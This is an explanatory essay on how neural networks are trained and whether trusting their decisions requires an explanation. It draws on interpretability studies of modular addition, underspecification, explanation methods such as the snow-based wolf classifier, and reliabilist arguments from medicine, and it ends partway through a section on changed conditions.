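# Whether neural networks can be verified in terms humans understand, and whether trust requires explaining each decision

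## What a neural network is and how it is trained

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, through a long series of simple calculations. Its builders run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers in those calculations until the outputs fit many examples, rather than writing out rules for the task. Almost a billion people now use systems built on such networks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Whether people can check such a program, and whether they need to understand its individual decisions before trusting it, depends partly on what it consists of and where its contents came from.

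### Layers of weighted sums

Mathematically, a neural network is a function, a rule that gives one output for each input. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2024) describe simple networks as functions with parameters, which are adjustable numbers. The form of the calculation stays the same, and the parameters determine the output for each input.

The basic unit of the calculation is the neuron, which owes its name to a loose resemblance to cells in the brain. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number of its own (a weight), adds up the products, and adds one further number (the bias). In many networks the total then goes through a function called ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b, the neuron computes

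ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

*Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the relative importance of an input, and a bias as a threshold that the weighted sum of the inputs has to exceed.

In an invented example, a lender wants to score each loan applicant on two facts, income and existing debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. Neuron A has a weight of 2 on income, a weight of −1 on debt and a bias of −1. Ruth has an income of 4 and a debt of 3, so the sum is 2×4 − 1×3 − 1 = 4. ReLU leaves this unchanged because it is positive. For someone with an income of 1 and the same debt, the sum would be −2, and ReLU would turn it into 0.

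A layer is a group of neurons that take the same inputs and pass their results to the next layer. Suppose neuron B is in the same layer as neuron A and has a weight of −1 on income, a weight of 1 on debt and a bias of 0. For Ruth, its sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. An output neuron without a ReLU then combines the two results, with a weight of 1 on neuron A's, a weight of −3 on neuron B's and a bias of −2. Ruth's score is therefore 4 − 0 − 2 = 2, and the lender grants a loan whenever the score is above zero. Omar has the same income as Ruth but a debt of 6. Neuron A gives 1 for him and neuron B gives 2, so his score is 1 − 6 − 2 = −7 and the lender turns him down.

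Without ReLU, stacking layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum, as the course notes in ESIEE's *Neural Networks* show. The lender's two layers would collapse into one formula, 5×income − 4×debt − 3, for every applicant. With the ReLUs in place, neuron B contributes nothing until debt exceeds income, so the network computes 2×income − debt − 3 for Ruth and the steeper 5×income − 4×debt − 3 for Omar. The output of any network of weighted sums and ReLUs is made of straight pieces that join at bends, with a different formula on each piece. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons*, part of an online textbook, attributes ReLU's popularity to its simplicity and good results, and notes that newer functions can do better in many cases. Those newer functions are smooth curves that do roughly the same job.

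### Parameters and activations

The weights and biases are the network's parameters. The lender's network has nine parameters, three for each of its three neurons. They stay the same for every applicant, and an engineer can copy them to a disk and study them.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing one input. With the same nine parameters, Ruth's application produces activations of 4 and 0 in neurons A and B, and Omar's produces 1 and 2. A claim about a single decision, meaning one input and the network's output for it, has to hold only for the activations that input produced. A claim about the network's general behaviour has to hold for every set of activations the parameters could produce, including those from inputs nobody has yet supplied.

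### Training

In practice, a program finds the nine numbers, usually starting from random values. It measures how bad the current values are using the loss, a single number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the ones people want. One common loss is the square of the difference between the output and the target. Suppose the right score for Ruth, according to the lender's records, is 3. The network gives 2, so the loss on this example is (2 − 3)² = 1.

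The usual method of reducing the loss is gradient descent. For each parameter, the training program calculates how fast the loss would change if that parameter alone moved a little. The full list of these rates is the gradient. The program then shifts every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and shifts it further where the rate is larger. Take the weight of 1 that the output neuron gives to neuron A. Neuron A's activation for Ruth is 4, so the score rises four times as fast as this weight does, and the rate for the loss is 2 × (2 − 3) × 4 = −8. The minus sign means that a larger weight gives a smaller loss. With a step size of 0.01, which a person picks, the weight moves from 1 to 1.08. The same calculation for the other eight parameters gives these values:

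| Neuron | Parameters before the step | Parameters after the step |
|---|---|---|
| A (income, debt, bias) | 2, −1, −1 | 2.08, −0.94, −0.98 |
| B (income, debt, bias) | −1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |
| Output (A, B, bias) | 1, −3, −2 | 1.08, −3, −1.98 |

Neuron B's row does not change because its activation was 0 for Ruth, and a small change to its parameters would not have affected her score. Her score is now about 2.90, and the loss on her example has dropped from 1 to about 0.01.

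Omar's score has also moved, from −7 to about −6.14, although the step did not use his record. All the examples share one set of parameters, so correcting one applicant's score shifts the others. Training programs therefore use the average loss over many examples and repeat the step many times. *Growing Neural Networks* (2025), which applies gradient descent to a network's size as well as its weights, repeats the standard caution that gradient descent may miss the lowest loss overall but often finds a good low point nearby.

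A network can have a low loss on its training examples and still do badly on new ones, so trainers hold some examples back to test it on. Donner and colleagues describe a network that sorts pictures into dogs, bears and humans. Getting about a third of the unseen pictures right is no better than guessing, but they count getting nine in ten right as persuasive evidence that the network has learned the task.

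People make many of the choices in this process. They pick the examples, the number and size of the layers, the loss, the update rule and the step size, and they decide when to stop. The loss takes particular judgement. *Lecture Notes* (2023), an introduction to network architectures, treats it as something the designer has to model adequately, and lists the weights and biases as what the network learns. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." For example, applying the update rule to Ruth's record gave neuron A its weight of −0.94 on debt. Neurons also get their roles from training rather than from a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes image networks in which training, with no hand-coding, produced early layers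 that respond to edges and simple shapes and deeper layers that respond to faces.

### Language models

A language model, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, works the same way on a far larger scale. Its input is a piece of text, cut into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its output is a list of probabilities, one for each token that might come next. To write a reply, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

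When a network trains on text, the target for each prediction is the next token, which the text already contains. The loss is small when the network gave that token a high probability and large when it gave it a low one. The standard formula is the negative logarithm of the probability, so the loss is about 0.69 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. Developers call this stage pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

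Developers then train the model further on feedback. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's outputs, and the training program changes the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some scores come from human preferences, and others come from automatic checks on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. People supply the feedback or the checks, but the update rule still sets the parameters.

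Most language models use a design called the transformer. Barez and colleagues describe each layer as containing a block of weighted sums with ReLU or one of its variants in between, much like the lender's network. Each layer also contains an attention module, which carries information from one token's position to another's. How much one token draws on another depends on the text, so these attention weights are activations, despite their name. The parameters are the fixed numbers the network uses to compute them.

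The biggest difference is the number of parameters. A language model has billions or more, and a person reading one per second, day and night, would need almost 32 years to read one billion.

### Tests, explanations and proofs

Someone who has to rely on a network might ask for test results, an explanation, or a proof. Test results show how often the network's output was correct, but only on the inputs tested. An explanation describes, in terms a person can follow, how the network got from an input to its output, whether or not that output was right. A proof shows mathematically that a precisely stated property holds for every input in a given range, but it need not help anyone understand how the network works.

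The lender's network is small enough to allow all three. To test it, the lender could run it on a thousand past applicants and count how often the score disagreed with the loan's outcome. The lender could explain Omar's refusal by saying that his debt exceeds his income, which switches on neuron B and takes 6 points off his score. That explanation is accurate but incomplete. Without neuron B his score would still have been −1 and the lender would still have refused him, so even in a network this small, identifying the reason takes some care.

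The network's weights can be used to prove that more debt never raises an applicant's score if income stays the same. Neuron A has a negative weight on debt, so extra debt either lowers its activation or leaves it at zero, and neuron A counts in the applicant's favour. Extra debt either raises neuron B's activation or leaves it at zero, and neuron B counts against the applicant. Extra debt therefore cannot raise the score through either neuron. This proof covers every possible income and debt, which no number of test cases could do. It does not show that the lender's decisions are good, because a proof covers only the property that someone has written down. It also depends on the signs of certain weights. Those signs stayed the same in the training step in the table, so the proof still holds after that step, but further training could flip one of them.

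Testing, explanation and proof differ in how well they work for large networks. Testing remains practical. Barez and colleagues call it fast, inexpensive and scalable, but note that tests can confirm that a model has an ability and can never confirm that it lacks one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that results from before a model's release do not reliably predict how it will perform in real use. Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain a trained network's internal computation in terms a person can understand. Barez and colleagues, who work in that field, judge the results costly and often incomplete. As for proofs, a person can check the signs of nine weights by eye but not those of a billion, and a proof that a computer assembled from millions of small steps might be valid without teaching its reader anything.

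Anyone deciding how far to rely on a network faces two questions. Does a person need an explanation of a particular decision to have good reason to trust it, or is it enough to know how people trained the network and how often it has been right? Can anyone prove that a large network behaves correctly and, if so, could a person follow the proof?

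## Knowing the training procedure and knowing what the network does

A person can know exactly how engineers trained a network and still not know what the trained network does. Knowing the training procedure means knowing the loss, the update rule, the examples and the settings. Knowing what the network does can mean two things. One is knowing the learned algorithm, the general method by which the trained parameters turn any input into an output. The other is knowing the computation on one input, the series of activations that produces a particular decision.

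The training procedure for the lender's network is gradient descent on a squared error over past loans. The learned algorithm computes a score that rises with income and falls with debt, and falls faster once debt exceeds income. For Omar's application, the computation produces activations of 1 and 2 and combines them into a score of −7. Nobody could work out the learned algorithm from the training procedure alone, because the procedure would be the same for a lender with quite different borrowers. Omar's application isn't enough either, because it doesn't show how the network treats someone whose debt is below their income.

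Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computer program: functional transparency (knowing which algorithm it carries out), structural transparency (knowing how the code carries out that algorithm) and run transparency (knowing how the program ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and data). She notes that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that results from it, and that people can know the first without knowing the second. Run transparency covers hardware faults as well as activations. For example, cosmic rays can flip stored bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody would find that fault by studying the algorithm or the code. Creel also warns against assuming that tracing one run is enough to understand the whole program, since a baffling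 program may still have one simple path, such as one that immediately prints an error message.

The wider debate uses the term "epistemic opacity", which comes from work on computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that matter for justifying the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. He attributes this to computations too fast and too complex for people to follow. Creel replies that the obstacles are size and the difficulty of seeing how many simple steps jointly produce a result, not speed, since anyone can check the log of a fast calculation afterwards. A person with the weights of an image network could, with patience, trace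 every neuron's response to a photograph and still not know why the network classified it correctly.

### Short recipes and long results

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, offer a reason for this gap. Fewer than 100 lines of code, which students learn to understand, can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network consists of millions of weights. They argue that people have so far needed a compact description to understand something, and that some tasks may not have one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go.

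Their explanation is that most of the information in a trained network comes from the world. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but they can't derive those facts from a general principle. A network that recognises balloons has to store something similar. At the time, engineers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not interpret even the shrunken networks.

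This is a conjecture about networks with broad abilities, and Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing them. It concerns understanding a whole network, so particular behaviours may still have short descriptions. Researchers have since extracted millions of features from large language models. Features are patterns in the activations that seem to represent something people can name. Barez and colleagues nevertheless warn that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

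### What a clean test record supports

Someone who knows only the recipe can still test the result. Suppose the lender tries its network on 10,000 applications that played no part in training, picked at random from the same population as its future applicants, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

This chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.0003. The lender can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the network errs on at most 0.03% of applications. The calculation doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works equally well for nine parameters or a trillion. Tighter bounds need proportionally more tests, and showing that the error rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean results.

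An error rate of 0.03% still allows about 300 errors in a million decisions, and the bound does not show which decisions they are. Suppose one applicant in 5,000 is a seasonal worker, and the network gets every seasonal worker wrong and everyone else right. A random sample of 10,000 applications has about a 14% chance of including no seasonal workers, in which case the lender would see no errors. If the lender then advertises to seasonal workers until they make up one applicant in 50, the error rate rises to 2% without any change in the network's parameters.

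The bound also no longer applies if the parameters change. Barez and colleagues point out that when developers update a model after release, the old results describe an earlier version. For language models, even the starting assumption is hard to meet, because training text gathered from the web often contains the test questions, and a single copy can inflate the score.

### Two ways to add on a clock

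Test results also don't show which algorithm produced them. The best-understood examples come from small networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Researchers usually replace 12 with a prime number.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to get almost all the others right too, a delayed jump in accuracy that researchers call grokking.

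By studying the weights and activations, they worked out the algorithm. The network places each number at an angle on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. The network then adds the two angles using the standard formulas

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

The total, 390°, points in the same direction as 30°, or one o'clock. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total, so the right answer scores 1.

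Wrong answers can score almost as high, however. Two o'clock scores 0.87, and on a circle of 113 numbers the right answer's neighbours score 0.998. The network widens the gap by repeating the calculation on several circles, each with a different spacing (its frequency), and adding up the scores. On a second clock face that puts consecutive numbers 150° apart, two o'clock scores −0.87. Over both circles, the right answer totals 2 and no wrong answer totals more than 1.

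The network trained to add numbers modulo 113 used five circles, each corresponding to a frequency. When Nanda and colleagues removed those five frequencies, the network's performance fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it. A formula with five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

Some networks learn this task with a different method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers to add modulo 59. In one version they held the attention weights constant, which removed the network's easiest way of multiplying one input by another. The network still reached 100% accuracy, but it used an algorithm they named Pizza, in contrast to the angle-adding Clock.

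Pizza averages the two points on the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoints between 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all lie on the same line through the centre, at 15°. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 1 on the clock lies on this line. Each other sum has its own line, so the network can compute the answer from the line the midpoint lies on. These lines cut the circle into slices.

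Unlike Clock, this method works poorly when the two numbers sit opposite or nearly opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although the sums differ. A prime modulus has no exact opposites, but the midpoint of two nearly opposite numbers is so close to the centre that the signal is weak. In symbols, Pizza multiplies each score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, where a and b are the inputs and w is the angle between consecutive numbers.

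Zhong and colleagues showed the difference by reducing each network to a single circle. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain gaps between the inputs, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the gap. Both networks answer all 3,481 sums correctly when intact, but they differ in how strongly they favour the right answer on a given sum.

The same researchers then trained many networks with designs between the two. As they let the attention weights vary more with the input, the networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more variation before they switched. Only 34% of the one-layer networks met the researchers' strict test for a circular arrangement of the numbers, as did between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or looping curves, and the paper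 leaves their algorithms largely unexplained.

### The same recipe with a different random seed

Clock and Pizza came from slightly different designs, so someone who had read these results could guess from a network's design which one it had learned. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, removed that clue by training 50 image-recognition networks on ImageNet with the same design, data and settings. The networks differed only in their random seed, the number that sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They all scored about 76% on ordinary test pictures, with a spread of about a tenth of a percentage point, but the spread was more than ten times as wide on heavily pixelated pictures.

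D'Amour and colleagues call a training recipe underspecified when it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in other conditions. The held-out score can't be used to choose between these networks, so which one training produces is left to chance. Strictly, the recipe, seed, data and hardware together determine the network. But we find out what that network does with a pixelated picture by training it and running it, which shows the output but not how the network reached it.

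More recent work suggests that training may determine more about a network's method than these results imply, if the method is described abstractly enough. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out one method. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency picks out a group of plausible answers, and the right answer is the one the groups have in common.

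McCracken and colleagues predicted from this that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and confirmed it in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler designs without attention. But their template treats the frequencies as random draws, so it does not predict which ones a given network will use. Clock and Pizza networks also still differ at a lower level, and this difference affects how strongly a network favours its answer on a particular sum.

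A neural network can look more complicated than it is. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime convert multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. These networks had seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested an algorithm with no simple description. That impression came from using a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the corresponding tool for multiplication, only a few frequencies stand out. This result weakens the inference that a network has no short description because nobody has found one, though modular arithmetic has an exact mathematical structure and recognising balloons does not.

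### Whether a theory of learning could close the gap

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that knowledge of training can go much further. Researchers already know the design, the data, the loss and the update rule, and they can record every weight and activation at every step. The difficulty, in the paper's view, is complexity, and physics has dealt with complex systems before. Engineers built steam engines largely by trial and error, and the effort to explain them helped to produce thermodynamics, which explained much more than engines.

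They give five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

- Mathematics fully describes learning in some simplified settings, such as networks with no ReLU or similar function between the layers.
- Learning becomes easier to analyse in limiting cases, such as a network of infinite width.
- Simple empirical laws capture some large-scale quantities. Scaling laws, for instance, relate a model's performance to its size and to the data and computing power used in training.
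- Researchers can isolate the effects of some settings, such as the step size, and carry good values over from small models to large ones.
- Similar behaviour and similar internal representations appear across different models and tasks.

The proposed theory would resemble mechanics and predict averages and other broad statistics of training. Its proponents say it "should not aim to describe everything". They expect it to support mechanistic interpretability the way physics supports biology.

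Lillicrap and Kording had already questioned a similar analogy about brains. Temperature and pressure summarise a gas well because its atoms are interchangeable and keep little trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and shaped by the animal's whole life. Trained weights look more like brain cells than gas atoms in this respect. But Lillicrap and Kording object to the idea of a compact model that could itself do what the brain does, and Simon and colleagues are seeking something less demanding. A theory could accurately predict a network's average error without containing what the network has learned about balloons.

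A theory of this kind could give probabilities for a single decision. It might predict how often networks trained by a given procedure err on a given type of input, or what share of random seeds would produce a network that refuses Omar. In the simplest solvable settings, it could predict the output for any applicant, because the mathematics gives the trained network's entire function. Large language models are far from those settings. Even a perfect forecast that 97% of seeds would lead to Omar's refusal would not show whether the lender's actual network refused him because of neuron B.

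Research on how mechanisms form during training comes closer to describing what happens inside a particular network. Nanda and colleagues tracked their modular-addition network's loss during training, both with only the five important frequencies kept and with those five removed. They found that the network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the angle-adding mechanism, and then lost the memorised answers as a penalty on large weights removed them. Test accuracy jumped in the last of these three phases, after the mechanism was in place, so most of its construction would not have shown up in test scores.

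Training history may also explain why a network has parts that now do little. The Pizza network had three extra circles that were well suited to the nearly opposite pairs its main circles handle badly, but the extra circles contributed little to its final answers. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they formed early to compensate for this weakness, then shrank as training continued.

Such studies have so far required considerable knowledge of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues could define their two measurements only because they had already worked out the algorithm and its frequencies. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) adds that measurements like these describe how training proceeds without explaining why the updates push the weights that way. Barez and colleagues report that some researchers now study training hoping to predict a model's abilities before its release. Such predictions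 would be useful even without a full explanation of any one decision.

### Tracing an output to training examples

Training-data attribution tries to identify the training examples responsible for a single output. The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the network and see how the output changes, but repeating this for every example in a large dataset would take far too much computation. Gradient-based methods estimate the effect instead. Another approach searches the training text for passages that match a language model's output word for word.

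The training step on Ruth's record raised Omar's score by 0.86. A gradient-based method can estimate this rise without recalculating the score. It multiplies each parameter's shift by the rate at which Omar's score responds to that parameter, then adds the results. For instance, the weight that neuron A gives to debt moved by 0.06. Because Omar's debt is 6, his score rises six times as fast as that weight, so the weight contributes 0.36. The contributions from all the parameters add up to 0.80, a little less than the actual rise, because the rates themselves change as the parameters move. One family of methods adds up estimates like this over many training steps.

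Attribution can help someone investigate a decision. If a few mislabelled loans had lowered Omar's score, attribution might find them, and the lender could correct the records and retrain. Barez and colleagues also describe work in which researchers study a network's internals to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then check it using attribution or a search of the training text.

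However, Barez and colleagues note that attribution methods credit a behaviour entirely to the training data and ignore the computation inside the network. A Clock network and a Pizza network can learn from the same pairs of numbers, and a list of the pairs that most influenced an answer would not explain how either network adds. In the lender's case, attribution shows that Ruth's record raised Omar's score by 0.86, but not what neuron B contributed to that score.

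## Whether trust in a decision requires an explanation of it

The lender can know how engineers trained its network, how often the network has been right and which past loans pushed Omar's score up or down, and still not know why the network refused him. Many people think nobody should rely on the refusal until someone supplies the reason. Their argument has three premises:

1. Relying on a decision takes grounds that bear on that particular decision.
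2. An average error rate does not show which decisions are wrong.
3. An explanation shows whether a decision rests on good reasons.

The conclusion that trusting a decision requires an explanation of it does not follow from the premises alone, because an explanation might be only one of several suitable grounds for trust. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that nothing else can separate good decisions from bad ones.

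*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) distinguishes trusting a prediction, which means being willing to act on it, from trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably in use. Evidence can support one kind of trust without supporting the other.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

Suppose two classifiers that sort photographs of wolves and huskies each get 95 out of 100 test photographs right. One responds to the animal's muzzle and ears. The other responds to snow, because most of the wolves in the collection stand in snow and most of the huskies don't. Their test scores give no reason to prefer either, but someone with a photograph of a husky in a snowy garden has good reason to trust the first classifier's answer and not the second's.

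Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a classifier of the second kind. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour or pose. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight of the predictions were right, but the classifier had misclassified one husky in snow and one wolf without snow.

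The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with explanations marking the parts of each that had contributed to the prediction, and answered the same questions again.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
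| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment had no comparison group that simply looked at the photographs twice, so a second look may account for some of the change. The flaw was also visible to anyone once a picture highlighted it.

Ribeiro and colleagues found a less artificial case in a classifier that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94.0% of held-out posts right. Explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. A second version, trained after people had removed many such clues, scored 88.6% on the held-out posts. But on web pages about the same two subjects, the original scored 57.3% and the cleaned version 69.0%. Anyone choosing by held-out score would have picked the worse classifier. People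 recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, were good at picking the better one after seeing explanations for at most six posts.

These results show that a classifier can score well on a test while using a bad method, and that explanations can expose the method. They don't show that every decision needs an explanation. In both experiments, people judged whether to trust the whole classifier after seeing explanations of a handful of its decisions. Once an engineer knows about the snow, the remedy is to retrain the classifier or test it on huskies in snow, rather than to explain its next thousand answers. If a representative sample of explanations had revealed only good reasons, the engineer would have had some grounds for trusting later decisions without explanations.

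### What an explanation can show

The students could recognise snow as a bad reason because they already knew that snow in the background doesn't make an animal a wolf. In other cases, an explanation doesn't show whether the reason is good. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals were sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care and the extra care lowered their death rate. Asthma is therefore a good reason to predict survival if the patient will receive that care, but using the prediction to send the patient home would be dangerous. To recognise this, a doctor needs to know that the data measured deaths among patients who had been treated.

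Explanations help even less when the task is misconceived. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to classify people as criminals or non-criminals. They reported about 95% accuracy. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original network had not merely memorised its examples. A complete explanation of one of its decisions might cite the distance between a man's eyes and the curve of his mouth. Durán argues that neither this explanation nor the accuracy figure would justify believing that the man is a criminal.

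An explanation may not match what the network computed. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that most explanations of complex models come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the reader cannot tell which, just as an average error rate does not show which decisions are wrong.

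Even an imitation that makes the same predictions as a model may base them on different information. Suppose, in Rudin's example, that a model uses age and criminal history but not race to predict whether a prisoner will be arrested again after release. Because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, an imitation could reproduce the model's predictions using race, and a judge would then read that the model predicts an arrest because the prisoner is black. Rudin suspects that something like this happened when journalists at ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. They fitted a simple model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too, which does not follow.

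Some explanations leave out so much that they would look the same for a right answer and an absurd one. Rudin shows two heat maps of a single photograph, one marking the evidence for a husky and the other marking the evidence for a flute. The maps are nearly identical because both show which part of the photograph the network uses, but not how it uses it.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) argues that an explanation program only moves the problem from the network to the explainer, because the program is itself an algorithm that people cannot fully follow. That seems too strong. Engineers can test an explanation program on networks whose workings they already know, and rely on it if it does well. But the tests would show only that the program is reliable, so someone who insists on explanations would still be trusting one program on its record.

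*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, accepts that post hoc explanations only approximate a network's reasoning. It argues that they can still help doctors understand how a system behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. Even if these explanations help on average, one could still mislead a doctor about a particular patient.

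Rudin would avoid the problem by using models simple enough to read, at least for high-stakes decisions. She denies that this usually reduces accuracy when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or income. For predicting new arrests, a model with three rules about age and past crimes matched the accuracy of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If a readable model does equally well, little is lost by demanding an explanation, and the lender, with only two facts about each applicant, has a weak excuse for refusing to give one. Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder even to define for images, where neural networks have large advantages. She thinks some forms of it are possible there without losing accuracy, but a network that interprets photographs or writes text can't be reduced to three rules. Insisting on a readable model in these cases could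 mean giving up much of what such networks can do.

### Trust based on reliability

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. For nearly a century, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain because it worked, before anyone understood how. They prescribe lithium for the same reason, though how it stabilises mood is still uncertain. Treatments with persuasive explanations have also harmed people. Surgeons preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because theory suggested that removing more tissue would prevent a recurrence, until clinical trials showed otherwise. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped a trial early when those who received it with a form of vitamin A developed more cancer and died more often. In each case, a doctor who asked for a mechanism instead of a trial would have chosen badly.

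The philosophical version of this position is reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. Alvin Goldman, who developed the view, compared such a process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck.

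Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that a researcher is justified in believing the result of a computer simulation if the simulation is reliable, even though it has too many steps for anyone to check. They call this view "computational reliabilism". Durán and Jongsma extend it to medical AI. In their example, a hospital uses a system called dose-AI to calculate chemotherapy doses. The staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because the system is reliable, even if nobody can say how the system calculated it.

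If dose-AI is reliable for patients like this one, that is a reason to trust the dose it recommends for this patient, just as a thermometer's reliability is a reason to trust today's reading. But it is hard to decide which patients count as similar, because every patient belongs to many groups, and a system can be reliable for some groups and not for others.

Reliability in this sense takes more than a record of right answers. Durán and Formanek list four sources of it:

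- Verification and validation, which mean checking that the program correctly solves its mathematical model and that the results match observations of the world.
- Robustness analysis, which compares differently built models to see whether they give the same result.
- The history of similar methods, including their failures.
- The judgement of experts, which they consider a rather weak source on its own.

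Durán and Formanek also depart from ordinary reliabilism on one point. Goldman's version requires that the process be reliable, but not that anyone show it is. They let a researcher believe a result without inspecting every step, but require reasons for thinking that the methods used to check the simulation are sound. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

Durán later uses this richer notion of reliability, a tendency to give true answers across a suitable range of cases, to reject the criminality network despite its accuracy. He argues that developers can manufacture a high score through their choice of data and settings. This restriction is sensible, but it brings his position closer to its rival. Deciding that faces are no guide to crime requires knowing what would be a good basis for the judgement, the same sort of knowledge the students used when they saw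 the snow. Reliabilists can use that knowledge once, when they assess the system, while their opponents want someone to use it for every decision.

Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about whether trust needs transparency, meaning access to a system's inner workings. They set out to show that it does not, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues noticed the conflict in their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021). The two statements are compatible if transparency helps developers to assess a system and users can then do without it, but Durán and Jongsma leave the details for later work.

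Suppose an oracle that never gives reasons has correctly answered ten million questions, chosen at random from those people want to ask. If someone asks it another question of the same sort, the chance of a wrong answer is, by the calculation for clean test records, at most about three in ten million, with 95% confidence. Refusing to believe the answer because it lacks an explanation would be hard to defend, particularly for someone who believes doctors and textbooks with far worse records. So trust doesn't always require an explanation. An average doesn't show which answers are wrong, but this matters less as the number of wrong answers approaches zero.

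### Changed conditions and rare failures

No existing system has the oracle's record, and a record only covers the conditions under which it was collected. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. In doubtful cases, it correctly leans towards a serious diagnosis for patients whose postcode is near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm still gives those patients the more serious diagnosis, and some have operations they don't need.

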